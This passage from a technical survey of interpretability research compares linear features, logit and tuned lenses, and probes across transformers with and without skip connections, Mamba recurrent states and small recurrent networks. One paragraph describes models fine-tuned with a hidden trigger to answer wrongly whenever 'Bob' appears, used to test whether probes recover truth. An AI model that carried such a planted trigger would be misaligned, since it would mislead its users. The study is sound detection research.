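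According to Lee and colleagues, Park, Choe and Veitch connect the different senses of linearity by defining an inner product under which a concept's offset, probe and steering vector correspond to one another. The inner product has to be specially chosen because the softmax doesn't fix the angles between vectors. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) restates the reason, which is that multiplying all token vectors by an invertible matrix $A$, and all context vectors by $A^{-\top}$, leaves every probability unchanged. If $A$ doubles the first coordinate, the difference between "cat" and "dog" changes from $(1, -1)$ to $(2, -1)$ and the context changes from $(3, 1)$ to $(1.5, 1)$. The log-odds is still 2, but the angle between the vectors is different.

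Lee and colleagues doubt part of the evidence for this geometry. Park and colleagues found that vectors for unrelated concepts were nearly perpendicular under their inner product, but random vectors in a space with thousands of dimensions are also nearly perpendicular.

### Frequency in the training data

The training objective is the same for every concept, so it can't explain why a model represents only some of them linearly. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) looked for an explanation in the training data. They studied factual relations, such as that between a country and its largest city, in OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J (6 billion parameters).

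For each relation, they built an affine map from the subject's vector in a middle layer to the final vector that produces the answer. The map uses the derivative averaged over eight examples, much as the Jacobian lens uses one averaged over general text. To test the map causally, they used it to edit the subject's vector, for instance to try to make the model name the guitar instead of the trumpet as Miles Davis's instrument. The relation's causality score is the share of edits that produce the intended answer.

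Scores were higher for relations whose subjects and answers appeared together more often in the training text, with a correlation of 0.82. They correlated less with the frequency of the subjects alone (0.66) or the answers alone (0.59). Average scores exceeded 0.9 once the pairs had appeared together about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 times for GPT-J and 4,000 times for OLMo-1B. Merullo and colleagues could examine checkpoints from different stages of training for the OLMo models, and each model's threshold was the same early and late in training.

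Accurate recall of facts does not guarantee that a model represents the relation linearly. Given a few examples in the prompt, OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of stars, but the causality score for this relation was only 44%. Each star and its constellation had appeared together only about 21 times on average.

All the relations in OLMo-7B pass through the same skip connections, so the connections can't account for the difference between the stars and the countries. The results don't establish that frequency causes linearity, since Merullo and colleagues did not train models on altered data. They also concern maps between subjects and answers, a different kind of linearity from a concept having a direction.

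### The gap in the middle layers

The theories of Jiang and colleagues and Park and colleagues apply only to the final layer, where the vector feeds into the softmax. Lee and colleagues point out that experiments usually find the clearest linear features in earlier layers. Probing and steering for sentiment work best in the middle of the network and less well towards the end. Probes for dates and locations stop improving about halfway through the network. In a study of six concepts, including refusal and truthfulness, probing and steering both worked best at layer 15 of a 28-layer model. Researchers found nonlinear representations most often in the last layer. Lee and colleagues list this mismatch between theory and experiment as an open problem.

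Skip connections offer a possible answer. If the softmax imposes a linear format on the final vector, perhaps the skip path carries that format back to earlier layers during training. The mechanism is real. Leaving normalisation aside, the training signal at the final vector, when the correct token is $t$, points along

$$u_t - \sum_s P(s)\,u_s,$$

which is a combination of unembedding vectors. The identity term in the derivative delivers this signal unchanged to every earlier layer. Each layer therefore has some incentive to write directly in the output's format.

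But two of this account's predictions don't fit the evidence. It predicts that linear features are strongest near the output, where the direct signal competes least with routes through other sublayers, but experiments find them strongest in the middle layers. It also predicts that earlier layers represent concepts along the unembedding's directions, but the country swaps in the middle layers of Gemma-3-4B usually worked along the J-lens directions and almost never along the unembedding's. The carried-back format may explain why the logit lens can read late layers, but not why there are linear features that the logit lens misses.

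An output layer can also influence earlier layers without skip connections. Training Inception v3 to make classes separable at the end affected the whole network, although the training signal had to pass through every layer. The steady rise in that network also suggests why it differs from language models. An image classifier has to produce one label, and Alain and Bengio's probes predicted that same label. A language model has to produce the next token, so its last layer can discard the sentiment of a review after earlier layers have used it.

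It may be more useful to treat each layer as the previous layer's output step. The matrix multiplication at the start of each sublayer and the averaging in attention both favour representing features as directions. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) suggests that layer normalisation may do so too, since rescaling a vector doesn't change its direction. All three would operate in the middle of a network, and none requires a skip connection.

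Nobody has yet turned these suggestions into a derivation like that of Jiang and colleagues. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), for example, analyses how many features one layer can store so that the next can retrieve them, but it assumes the features are linear. Skip connections could still strengthen the effect. In a residual network, dozens of later sublayers can directly read what a middle layer writes, while in a plain network only the next layer can. A format that suits many linear readers might be more likely to be linear, but this is untested.

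### Residual models with circular features

Additive skip connections are not sufficient for linear features in the strictest sense, where every concept has a single direction. GPT-2 and Mistral 7B have skip connections at every sublayer, but Engels and colleagues found exceptions in both models by grouping the directions that sparse autoencoders learned. Some groups placed the days of the week or the months of the year in order around a circle.

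A circle needs two dimensions. If Monday is at 0° and the days are about 51° apart, Tuesday and Sunday have the same horizontal coordinate, so that coordinate alone can't distinguish them. Any other single axis gives at least some days similar values. No single vector moves every day forward by one, because the steps between days point in different directions. The step from Thursday to Friday points about 154° away from the step from Monday to Tuesday, almost the opposite direction.

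A linear probe can still read the days from the circle. A matrix with two rows can read both coordinates, and a single row can detect one chosen day. On a circle of radius 1, Monday has a value of 1 along its own direction and its neighbours have 0.62, so a threshold of 0.8 picks out Monday. Engels and colleagues call the circles linear in the sense that they lie in a low-dimensional linear subspace. The circles refute the idea that every concept is one direction, but they are consistent with the idea that a linear map can read every concept.

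Engels and colleagues also tested whether models use the circles. Given prompts such as "Two days from Monday is", Llama 3 8B answered 29 of 49 weekday questions and 143 of 144 month questions correctly, and Mistral 7B answered 31 and 125. The researchers moved the starting day or month to a different point on its circle and replaced the rest of the activation vector with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as effectively as replacing the entire vector with one from a prompt containing the new starting day or month.

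One of their comparisons is also relevant to drift. They scored each intervention by subtracting the intended answer's logit from the original answer's, so a negative score means the model favoured the intended answer. Intervening at layer 6 of Mistral scored −2.32 with a plane that the autoencoder found at layer 8, but 0.029 with a plane fitted to the weekday prompts at layer 8. The circle therefore stayed in much the same plane across these layers, even though one of the two probes failed to transfer. A map's failure at another layer does not by itself prove that the concept has changed direction.

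*Arithmetic in the Wild* (Feucht, Haklay and colleagues, 2026) shows that a circle's presence doesn't reveal how the model calculates. To find the month six months after August, Llama-3.1-8B adds 6 and 8 to get 14 and then converts 14 to February, rather than rotating August halfway around the circle, as one might expect. When the researchers copied the relevant part of the stream from month questions into ordinary addition prompts, the model gave the predicted sum, or that sum plus 100, in more than 60% of cases, and never a month.

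The sum forms at the last token in layer 18, before probes can find a reliable circle of months there. This is compatible with the results of Engels and colleagues, who intervened on the starting month at its own token. The circle can identify the month at that token, and later layers can use that identity in a different format. The model represents the sums with several circles, whose periods include 2, 5 and 10, so the sums aren't single directions either.

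Even the weekday circle may be less continuous than it looks. In *Spokes, not a Ring*, Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) moved the weekday's vector around a fitted ring at layer 2 of Llama-3.1-8B. The effect on later layers and the output was small near each day and large in between, as expected from seven separate states. Engels and colleagues had suggested that the ring represents time continuously, because phrases such as "very early on Monday" move the vector towards Sunday. Gupta and colleagues reproduced the shift, but clock times moved the vector by at most 6.3°, while neighbouring days were 44° to 60° apart. Descriptions of the weather had effects of similar size to those of clock times.

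Time of day lay almost entirely outside the ring's plane, mainly along one axis at 88° to it. Moving the vector halfway to the next day along the ring changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving it the same distance along the part of the early–late difference outside the ring's plane changed the prediction by one to two hours. The model therefore has both a circular feature and something close to an ordinary linear feature at the same token.

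Gupta and colleagues also found that the circle combines additively with other content. They took 16-token excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and replaced the last word with each of the other six days. Changing the context mostly shifted all seven vectors together and left their arrangement intact. Subtracting this common shift reduced the scatter within each day from 0.65 to 0.23 of the circle's radius. This is superposition in the sense used earlier, except that one term in the sum is a point in a plane instead of a multiple of a single direction.

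### Necessity and sufficiency

Additive skip connections are not necessary for linear features. Word vectors have constant offsets without any layers, and classes become more linearly separable with depth in Inception v3. The evidence is weaker for features that a network uses, because the InceptionV1 example concerns image features that researchers studied in single neurons. None of these networks is a deep language model, so they don't show how many of a transformer's linear features would remain without its skip connections.

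Additivity is not sufficient either, if a linear feature has to be a single direction. Several residual models represent weekdays and months as circles, and word vectors learned without skip connections have a similar circle of months. The shape of these features seems to depend on the structure of the concept and its statistics in text. If a linear feature only has to be readable by some linear map, circles are not counterexamples. The relation between stars and their constellations in OLMo-7B is closer to a counterexample, since the model usually answers correctly but a single affine map captures the relation poorly. A better map might still exist, and the star's name could be linearly decodable even if its relation to the constellation is not.

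Skip connections may still help produce linear features. Jiang and colleagues show that the training objective can produce such features without skip connections, but they don't rule out that the connections make a difference in a deep network. Merullo and colleagues compare relations only within models that have skip connections, so they can't measure the connections' effect.

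## Transformers trained without skip connections

Transformers trained without skip connections provide a more direct test than word vectors or image classifiers, because researchers can apply the same lenses and probes to them as to ordinary transformers. Until 2023, deep versions were impractical to train because they learned almost nothing.

### Why removing them breaks training

Part of the problem is that attention averages. In a transformer with one head per layer and no MLPs, normalisation or skip connections, the vectors after $L$ layers are

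$$X_L = A_L A_{L-1}\cdots A_1\,X_0\,W,$$

where each row of $X$ is one token's vector, the $A_\ell$ are the attention weights, and $W$ is the product of all the value and output matrices. Every layer replaces each token's vector with an average over several tokens, so the tokens become more and more alike. Once they all have the same vector, the matrix $X$ has rank 1, and no later layer or probe can tell the tokens apart. This is called rank collapse. *Attention is Not All You Need* (2021) showed that in pure attention networks it happens doubly exponentially with depth.

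The effect appears with just two tokens. Suppose the first attends only to itself, the second attends equally to both, and the value and output matrices leave vectors unchanged. The two tokens' vectors start with length 1 and differ only slightly. The table shows how the size of their difference, relative to their length, changes.

| Design | Factor in first layer | Factor in 36th layer | Difference left after 36 layers |
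|---|---|---|---|
| No skip connections | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.000000001% |
| Skip connections, post-norm | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.003% |
| Skip connections, pre-norm | 0.75 | 0.99 | 18% |

The pre-norm model does best because each layer adds a vector of length 1 to a stream that keeps growing, so later averages have less effect. In real attention, the weights also change. As tokens become more alike, so do their attention scores, which makes the averaging more even and speeds up the collapse.

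Skip connections help because one route through the network bypasses every layer and carries the tokens' original differences to the end, but they don't fully prevent rank collapse. In *Deep Transformers without Shortcuts*, Bobby He, Martens and colleagues (2023) found that attention-only post-norm transformers also collapse at large depths, as the toy example suggests. They also cite earlier work showing that rank collapse can reduce the gradients of some attention parameters to zero, in which case training cannot undo the collapse.

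The other problem is conditioning. A matrix's condition number is its largest singular value divided by its smallest, which measures how unevenly it stretches different directions. When the number is large, the training signal is strong in a few directions and almost absent in the rest. If a sublayer's derivative is a diagonal matrix with entries 1 and 0.001, its condition number is 1,000, and two such sublayers in a row have a condition number of a million. A skip connection adds the identity to each sublayer's derivative, so the entries become 2 and 1.001 and the sublayer's condition number falls to about 2.

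Attention is especially prone to this. *Always Skip Attention* (Ji, Saratchandran and colleagues, 2025) studies vision transformers, which treat small patches of an image as tokens. It reports that attention fails to train without its skip connection, while the other parts still work reasonably well without theirs. *Cutting the Skip* (Ji, Martens and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, traces the problem to the start of training, when attention is spread almost evenly over all tokens. In a simulation with ten tokens, such an attention matrix had a condition number of about 730, compared with 1.1 when each token attended mostly to itself.

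### Four ways to repair it

He et al. were the first to train deep transformers with no skip connections. Their best method sets how similar the token vectors should be at each depth when training begins. At block $\ell$, the cosine between the vectors at positions $i$ and $j$ should be $e^{-\gamma_\ell|i-j|}$, where $\gamma_\ell$ shrinks with depth to 0.005. At the last block, vectors 100 positions apart then have a cosine of 0.61, so they have become more alike but remain distinct. To achieve this, they add a fixed bias to the attention scores, rescale the outputs by position, and initialize the query weights to zero. They derived the method for attention-only models, and ignoring the effect of the MLPs worked well enough in practice.

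They tested it on 36-block language models trained on Wikipedia articles and 32-block models trained on C4, a larger web dataset. An ordinary 36-block transformer without skip connections stalled at a loss of about 7.5, even with layer normalisation. The repaired models matched the training loss of standard ones, but needed about five times as many steps. Very deep versions learned slowly at first and then caught up. After 100,000 steps, a 108-block model had a loss of 3.42, compared with 3.12 for a 36-block one. After a million steps, their losses were 2.21 and 2.20, and a 72-block model had a lower loss than either, at 2.11.

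*Simplifying Transformer Blocks* (2023) shows that training without the skip connection around attention remains slower, even with an improved method for removing it. It points out that if every token attends only to itself, a transformer without MLPs starts out as a plain linear network, which multiplies each vector by the value and output matrices of every layer in turn. The choice of those matrices determines how well the signal gets through.

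*Cutting the Skip* changes only the starting weights of a transformer without skip connections. Ji and colleagues set the product of the value and output matrices to a scaled random rotation, which stretches all directions equally. They also add a multiple of the identity to the product of the query and key matrices, so that tokens tend to attend to themselves. On ImageNet, a 12-layer vision transformer reached 80.3% accuracy with skip connections and 61.4% without them. The new starting weights raised accuracy without skip connections to 78.1%. Adding SOAP, a second-order optimiser that takes more account of how weights interact than Adam does, raised it to 80.8%. SOAP without the new starting weights gave 77.0%, so both changes helped.

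The language models most relevant to this question come from *The Quantization Benefits of Residual-Free Transformers* (Ji, Sabanayagam and colleagues, 2026). They have 24 layers and 194 million parameters, and were trained on about 13 billion tokens of educational web text. The training recipe combines orthogonal starting weights, a second-order optimiser called KL Shampoo, and a schedule that makes attention scores smaller in deeper layers. The first two are essential. With default starting weights, the loss stalled near 7.4. With orthogonal weights but the AdamW optimiser, it was still 6.48 after 20,000 steps, whereas the full recipe reached 2.67.

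| Models without skip connections | Result without skips | Result with skips | Extra training cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language, 32 and 36 blocks | Same training loss | Same training loss | About 5 times as many steps |
| Images, 12 layers | 80.8% accuracy | 80.3% | None in passes through the data, but a costlier optimiser |
| Language, 24 layers, 194 million parameters | 43.5% average on eight tasks | 45.2% | None in steps, but a costlier optimiser |
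| Language, 24 layers, 730 million parameters | 45.7% average | 48.4% | As above |

The gaps in the last two rows are proportionally larger after subtracting the score expected from guessing, which is about 35% on these eight multiple-choice tasks. By that measure, the smaller model without skip connections scores roughly a sixth lower than its counterpart, and the larger one about a fifth lower. Ji and colleagues trained each model only once, so some of this difference could be luck.

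Most of the extra training time comes from the optimiser. With KL Shampoo, the smaller language model ran at 1.70 steps per second without skip connections and 1.56 with them. The ordinary model ran at 4.77 with AdamW. With Muon, a second-order optimiser that needs less computation, the model without skip connections reached 4.60 steps per second, but its final loss was higher.

*Orthogonal Self-Attention* (2026) replaces softmax attention with an attention matrix that is orthogonal by design. Such a model would be a poor test of the argument that averaging favours linear features, because its attention layers don't average tokens. An orthogonal matrix with no negative entries can only reorder tokens, so a layer that mixes them must use some negative weights.

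### What linear probes find in the image models

*Cutting the Skip* gives the best evidence so far about linear decodability in transformers without skip connections. Ji and colleagues trained 12-layer vision transformers with DINO, a method that learns from images without labels. They froze the models and fitted a linear classifier to predict the kind of object in each part of an image. The score is the overlap between the predicted and true regions, averaged over classes, where 100 is perfect. These are the scores after 300 passes through the data with AdamW.

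| Test set | One layer: with skips | One layer: without | Several layers: with skips | Several layers: without |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VOC2012 | 56.3 | 62.3 | 61.6 | 65.4 |
| COCO-Stuff | 24.6 | 24.9 | 26.7 | 28.0 |
| ADE20K | 23.7 | 22.5 | 26.0 | 26.3 |

The probes did about as well or better without skip connections in all but one comparison. A transformer can therefore learn rich, linearly decodable features without additive skip connections, at least for images. This is stronger evidence than the results from Inception networks, because these models share most of their architecture with language models.

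It is less certain that removing skip connections improves the features. With SOAP, the probes on several layers did better without skip connections after 200 passes, but worse on all three test sets after 300. The paper also scored the models on finding the main object in an image, using an algorithm that groups similar patches. Removing skip connections raised this score substantially with both optimisers. With AdamW, the score on VOC2012 rose from 32.3 to 53.5, and even a nine-layer model without skip connections scored 34.8.

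The researchers' explanation is that skip connections hinder the learning of abstract features by continually feeding early, shallow information into later layers. They cite a 2024 paper by Zhang and colleagues, *Residual connections harm generative representation learning*, in support. They suggest that a single layer of an ordinary model benefits from this mixture of early and late information on ADE20K, whose scenes are more complex. That would explain why the models without skip connections fell behind on ADE20K when the probe used one layer and caught up when it could use several.

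None of these tests shows whether the layers share coordinates, because the researchers fitted a new classifier for each model and choice of layers.

### Near-Gaussian activations in the language models

Ji and colleagues wanted their 2026 language models to still work when the models' numbers are stored with few bits, which is difficult if a few coordinates take extreme values. They measured excess kurtosis, which is kurtosis minus 3 and equals zero for a normal (Gaussian) distribution.

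Their cleanest comparison was between two models that differed only in their skip connections, with the same starting weights, optimiser, attention schedule, learning rate and data. At the end of training, the average excess kurtosis was 115 with skip connections and 0.01 without. An ordinary model trained with AdamW reached about 23,000. They propose that a layer without a skip connection rebuilds every coordinate as a weighted sum of many others, which averages out extreme values. A skip connection carries each coordinate forward, including any extreme values.

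It is tempting to infer that models without skip connections have no sparse features, meaning concepts that are absent from most tokens and strongly present in a few. But the measure looks at one coordinate at a time, and a concept's direction need not line up with any coordinate. Suppose a model has 768 dimensions, as the smaller language model does, and 768 independent features, each of which is present with strength 1 on 1% of tokens. If every feature has its own coordinate, each coordinate has an excess kurtosis of

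$$\frac{1-6p(1-p)}{p(1-p)} \approx 95 \quad\text{for } p = 0.01.$$

Rotating the vectors so that each feature is spread evenly over all the coordinates makes each coordinate an equal mixture of 768 features and lowers its excess kurtosis to $95/768$, or about 0.12. The paper describes a layer with a value of 0.259 as near-Gaussian. But the rotation preserves every feature, so a probe along any feature's new direction still gives readings with an excess kurtosis of 95.

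The measurement therefore can't determine whether the model has sparse linear features. Testing for them would require looking along learned directions, for instance with a sparse autoencoder. The result does remove one complication for a future logit lens test, because outlier coordinates that appear only at some depths are one possible reason for the lens's failures in ordinary models, and these models have almost none.

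### A skip connection hidden in the weights

A network with no skip connections on paper can still have one in its weights. When a token attends only to itself, an attention sublayer without a skip connection outputs $W_{OV}x$, which we can also write as

$$W_{OV}\,x = x + (W_{OV} - I)\,x.$$

This has the form $x + f(x)$, but any function can be written that way, so the form alone proves nothing. But if $W_{OV}$ starts at the identity, and a low learning rate or a penalty keeps it close, the sublayer passes its input on in the same coordinates with a small correction. A logit lens might work on such a model, but that wouldn't show that shared coordinates don't depend on skip connections.

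Ordinary weight decay would not remove the hidden connection, because it penalises the identity no more than any other rotation. The initial weights can therefore determine which of many equivalent coordinate systems a network uses, and initialising with the identity gives the one that the unembedding can read.

An MLP can hide a skip connection too, but at a considerable cost. Both ReLU and GELU, the smoother function that the 2026 language models use, satisfy

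$$\sigma(x) - \sigma(-x) = x,$$

so a pair of neurons can copy one coordinate exactly. Copying all 768 coordinates would take 1,536 of the 3,072 neurons in each of those models' MLPs. This fits a result by Karbevski and Mijoski (2025), who found that, for ReLU networks of a fixed width, MLPs with and without a skip connection generally compute different sets of functions. Training is unlikely to give up half of an MLP's neurons for copying unless something rewards it.

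By this standard, the vision transformers in *Cutting the Skip* are clean tests. The product of their value and output matrices starts as a random rotation, and their MLPs start with random orthogonal weights, so nothing preserves the coordinates from layer to layer at initialization. Tokens tend to attend to themselves, but the value and output matrices rotate the information they copy.

The main models of He and colleagues also start with orthogonal value and output matrices and are clean in the same sense. Another of their methods replaces the attention weights $A$ with $\alpha I + \beta A$, where $\alpha$ starts at 1 and $\beta$ at 0. They acknowledge that this amounts to a skip connection around part of the attention sublayer and so isn't strictly skipless. It keeps attention from averaging tokens together, but each token's own vector still passes through the value and output matrices.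 The method therefore weakens a test of what skip connections do for training more than it weakens a test of shared coordinates.

The 24-layer language models are harder to classify. Ji and colleagues write that the product of the value and output matrices starts close to a multiple of the identity, which would make each attention sublayer a partial hidden skip connection. But they also say that this step follows *Cutting the Skip*, where the product is a random rotation. Either way, the MLPs start with random orthogonal matrices that do not undo one another, so the coordinates change at every layer. These models are a reasonably clean test at the start of training. Whether they remain so could be checked by computing

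$$\frac{\operatorname{tr}(W_{OV})}{\sqrt{d}\,\lVert W_{OV}\rVert}$$

for the trained weights, summed over heads, where $d$ is the number of dimensions and $\lVert W_{OV}\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. It is 1 for a positive multiple of the identity and close to 0 for a random rotation.

### An experiment that would settle more

The main results for these language models concern loss, task accuracy and activation statistics, and don't show whether a logit lens, a tuned lens or a probe would work. A simple experiment to test this would compare four versions of one language model, with or without skip connections, and with sublayers that start either near the identity or as random rotations. For the identity start, the MLPs would need the copying pairs of neurons described above, since otherwise they would scramble what attention preserves.

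The two versions with skip connections provide the baseline. The other two separate three hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Logit lens, random start | Logit lens, identity start | Tuned lens, random start | Probes, random start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only an unchanged path keeps coordinates shared | Fails before the last layers | Works while weights stay near the identity | Works, with matrices far from the identity | As accurate as with skips |
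| Linear features also need such a path | Fails | Works while weights stay near the identity | Works poorly | Less accurate than with skips |
| Training aligns the layers anyway | Works | Works | Works, with matrices near the identity | As accurate as with skips |

The symmetry argument, the image results and the earlier comparison of small MLPs on handwritten digits all favour the hypothesis in the first row. Identity initialization alone cannot distinguish the three hypotheses, because they all predict that the lens will work at least while the weights stay close to their initial values.

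A fair comparison also has to account for how much each model has learned, which could be done by comparing the model without skip connections to an earlier checkpoint of the ordinary model that has the same loss. Several training runs per version would show how much the results vary by chance. For the tuned lens, it would be important to measure the contributions of the matrix and the constant separately, as Gurnee and colleagues did for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

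Two further checks would make the result easier to interpret. The first restricts the tuned lens's matrix to a rotation and a change of scale. If this version did as well as the unrestricted one, the layers would differ from the output mainly in their coordinates. The second rotates the vectors between two sublayers of the trained model and adjusts the neighbouring weights to match. Without skip connections, this leaves the model's predictions unchanged, so it would show how badly the logit lens does when the coordinates are certainly wrong.

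Steering would test the other half of what people mean by linear features, which is that the model uses them in its computation. In Gemma-3-4B, steering along a word's unembedding direction worked from as early as layer 7. In a model trained from a random initialization without skip connections, this should fail because the next sublayer replaces the vector. Steering along a direction found by a probe at that layer could still succeed, since the next sublayer also begins with a matrix multiplication and may have learned to read that direction. If it did succeed, the model would be using directions in its computation without an additive path to preserve them.

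Ji and colleagues have already done much of this experiment. They trained two models that differ only in their skip connections and published their code. At the speeds they report, training the smaller model without skip connections takes about eight hours on four H100 GPUs.

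## Recurrent states and altered skip connections

Some designs keep the addition but move it or change the skip path. Recurrent models such as Mamba store part of their content in a second memory outside the residual stream. Models with several parallel streams mix the streams' contents on the skip path before each addition.

### Two additive structures in Mamba

Mamba is a state-space model, a kind of language model that carries information between tokens without attention. Its blocks have ordinary pre-norm skip connections, so each token still has a residual stream running up through the layers. Each block also keeps a recurrent state, a large array of numbers that it updates at every token. If $x_t$ is the block's input at token $t$ and $s_t$ is its state,

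$$s_t = A_t s_{t-1} + B_t x_t,\qquad y_t = C_t s_t + D_t x_t.$$

The block passes $y_t$ through a gate and an output matrix and adds the result to the stream. $A_t$ determines how fast old content decays. Since the model computes $A_t$, $B_t$ and $C_t$ from the input, it can keep some content for a long time and drop the rest. Applying the rule repeatedly gives

$$s_t = \sum_{k\le t} (A_t A_{t-1}\cdots A_{k+1})\,B_k x_k.$$

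When these coefficients are fixed, the state is a weighted sum of linearly mapped vectors from earlier tokens, like the output of an attention head with a fixed pattern. The argument that averaging favours linear codes therefore also applies here to some extent.

However, the path that carries the state forward is not the identity. If two coordinates are multiplied by 0.9 and 0.5 at each token, a vector stored as $(1, 1)$ becomes about $(0.73, 0.13)$ after three tokens, and its direction turns by 35°.

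In *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024) tested several interpretability tools developed for transformers on Mamba and RWKV, two recurrent language models. The tuned lens worked on the residual streams of both. As in transformers, it predicted the next token better than the logit lens at every layer, and it improved steadily with depth. In Mamba's earliest layers, the lenses tended to return the input token, which Paulo and colleagues attribute to Mamba using the same matrix for input and output. The logit lens did much worse on these layers than on RWKV's earliest layers, but it performed similarly on the two models' later layers.

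Steering also worked in a Mamba model, though the effects were somewhat smaller than in BTLM, a transformer of similar size pretrained on the same data. The largest change in the probability of a behaviour was about 0.15 in Mamba and 0.2 in BTLM. Adding a vector to Mamba's recurrent state instead of the residual stream worked too. Doing both at once had only slightly more effect than either alone, perhaps because changing the stream already changes the state.

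The probing test used models fine-tuned to answer questions wrongly whenever the prompt contained the name "Bob". Linear probes were then trained on the residual stream, using easy questions that mentioned "Alice" instead. On hard "Bob" questions, a simple probe still separated true answers from false ones, scoring 0.78 in Mamba and 0.75 in BTLM, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Attention is therefore not necessary for any of these methods. Paulo and colleagues argue that the lenses depend only on pre-norm residual blocks, which these models share with transformers. The results fit that explanation, but every model they tested has such blocks, so the comparison can't show that the blocks are responsible.

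### Reading the recurrent state

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, looked for content in the state itself. The logit lens can't decode the state, because the state and the stream have different numbers of dimensions. Wang and Reid instead extended the Jacobian lens, which uses an average derivative to translate a vector into the final stream's format. For each block, they averaged the derivative of the final stream with respect to the state over 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and decoded the translated state with the model's output step.

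They tested the lenses on six families of prompts, each with known intermediate concepts that the lens should find. For each concept, they took its best rank among all tokens at any block. The score summarises how often that rank falls within the top $k$, for $k$ from 1 to 100, and a perfect lens would score 1. These are the results for the 2.7-billion-parameter Mamba-2.

| Task | State, Jacobian lens | Stream, Jacobian lens | Stream, logit lens | Stream, tuned lens | State and stream combined |
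|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-step questions | 0.557 | 0.475 | 0.379 | 0.441 | 0.679 |
| Multilingual | 0.615 | 0.362 | 0.449 | 0.446 | 0.647 |
| Order of operations | 0.795 | 0.460 | 0.647 | 0.666 | 0.807 |
| Poetry | 0.101 | 0.029 | 0.049 | 0.036 | 0.114 |
| Association | 0.237 | 0.058 | 0.027 | 0.036 | 0.231 |
| Typo correction | 0.706 | 0.303 | 0.292 | 0.279 | 0.714 |

The state lens beat all three stream lenses on every task. Shuffling the state's coordinates before applying the lens cut its scores to between 0.02 and 0.16, so the result depends on the particular directions in the state. On poetry, though, the lens scored only 0.101 without shuffling, against 0.049 with it.

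On some tasks, comparing against the stream's Jacobian lens overstates the state's advantage. On order of operations, the tuned lens reached 0.666 on the stream, which halves the gap to less than 0.13. The state may also hold more of the relevant content because it summarises all the tokens so far, whereas a stream vector belongs to one token.

The other Mamba models gave similar but less uniform results. The better of two versions of the state lens beat the stream's Jacobian lens on five of the six tasks in Mamba-1, and on five in one version of Mamba-3 and four in another. Mamba-3's recurrence rotates its state from token to token, so Wang and Reid had to express the state and the derivative in coordinates that rotate with the state before averaging. A fixed map can therefore read a state that the recurrence rotates, but only after the researcher accounts for the rotation.

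The state sometimes keeps a concept readable while the stream does not. One prompt was a question about what lies across the northern border of the US state that contains the Space Needle. At block 28 of Mamba-2, "Seattle" ranked first in the state lens from the end of "Needle" to the end of the prompt. In the stream, the city fell outside the top 100 at every block during the words "its northern border", then returned to first place at the last token. The opposite also happens. On a question about the month whose birthstone is the emerald, "May" became readable in the stream but never entered the state's top 100.

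Wang and Reid also measured how much the stream's derivatives vary with the text. At 200 positions in Mamba-2, they computed the exact derivative of the final stream vector with respect to the stream vector at an earlier layer for the same token. The average cosine between derivatives from different texts was 0.033 at layer 0, 0.161 halfway up the network and 0.537 at layer 56 of 64. The skip connections contribute the same identity term to every derivative. If everything else were unrelated from text to text, that term would make up about 3% of the derivative's squared size at layer 0 and 54% at layer 56. On this rough estimate, the identity term dominates only near the output, where the logit lens also usually works best.

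### Changing the state

The evidence that models compute with these state directions is weaker. When Wang and Reid exchanged two concepts along the lens directions in the state, the Mamba models gave the new answer to at most 1 of 90 two-step questions, no more than without the edit. They also removed up to ten lens directions from the state at each block in the middle half of Mamba-2, and all 37 previously correct answers stayed correct.

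An exchange can push a vector away from the intended concept, depending on what the vector already contains. Wang and Reid therefore designed an edit that always pushes from the old concept towards the new one:

$$x' = x + |x\cdot a|\,(b - a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the lens directions of the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1. Applied to Mamba-2's state alone, this put the new concept among the top five next words in 258 of 335 trials on prompts such as "Name a country". An exchange succeeded in one trial and random directions in none.

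Making the models say a word was easier than making them reason with it. On the two-step questions, the new edit to the state produced the right answer in 2 of 90 trials in Mamba-2 and 16 of 90 in Mamba-3. When the researchers also edited Mamba-3's stream, the model gave no right answers and usually named the substituted concept instead. For example, after an edit from Einstein to Newton, it answered "Newton" to a question whose correct answer was his first name, "Isaac".

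Pythia, a transformer of similar size, also failed, giving the intended answer in only 5 of 90 trials after exchanges in its stream. Without edits, the Pythia and Mamba models answered only 19 to 27 of the original questions correctly, so there was little reasoning to redirect.

The state lens is good evidence that content outside the residual stream can be linearly decodable. It applies the same matrix to every prompt, and the content decays or rotates before the lens decodes it. But the matrix is computed by differentiating through the rest of the block and all later blocks, each with its own skip connection. The model also learned what to store in the state while those connections were in place. The result therefore doesn't show that the state would be readable in a recurrent model without them.

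### Onion codes

A sum of vectors need not be readable by a linear map at all. Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained small gated recurrent networks to read up to nine random symbols and repeat them. Each network has a state $h_t$ that it updates by

$$h_t = (1 - z_t)\odot h_{t-1} + z_t\odot u_t,$$

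where $u_t$ is new content, $z_t$ is a gate with values between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies coordinate by coordinate. This is an addition with a skip path, but the gate scales both parts.

The researchers first looked for a separate linear subspace for each position in the sequence. They replaced the contents of these subspaces with values from another sequence and checked whether the network then repeated the corresponding symbols. This succeeded in all cases with 1,024 dimensions and in 91% of cases with 512, but never with 48 or 64. The smallest networks still repeated at least 95% of sequences perfectly.

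The networks had learned to store each symbol along the same direction in every position and to mark the position by the length of the vector. Csordás and colleagues call this an onion code, because a reader has to peel off the largest vector to see the next. To test it, they swapped one symbol for another by adding the difference between the two symbols' learned vectors, scaled for the position. This produced the intended sequence 83% of the time in networks with 48 dimensions and 87% in those with 64.

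A two-symbol example shows why a linear probe fails. Suppose symbol P has the direction $(1, 0)$ and symbol Q has $(0, 1)$, and the network adds the first symbol's direction at full size and the second's at a tenth.

| Sequence | State | First coordinate | Second symbol |
|---|---|---|---|
| P, P | (1.1, 0) | 1.1 | P |
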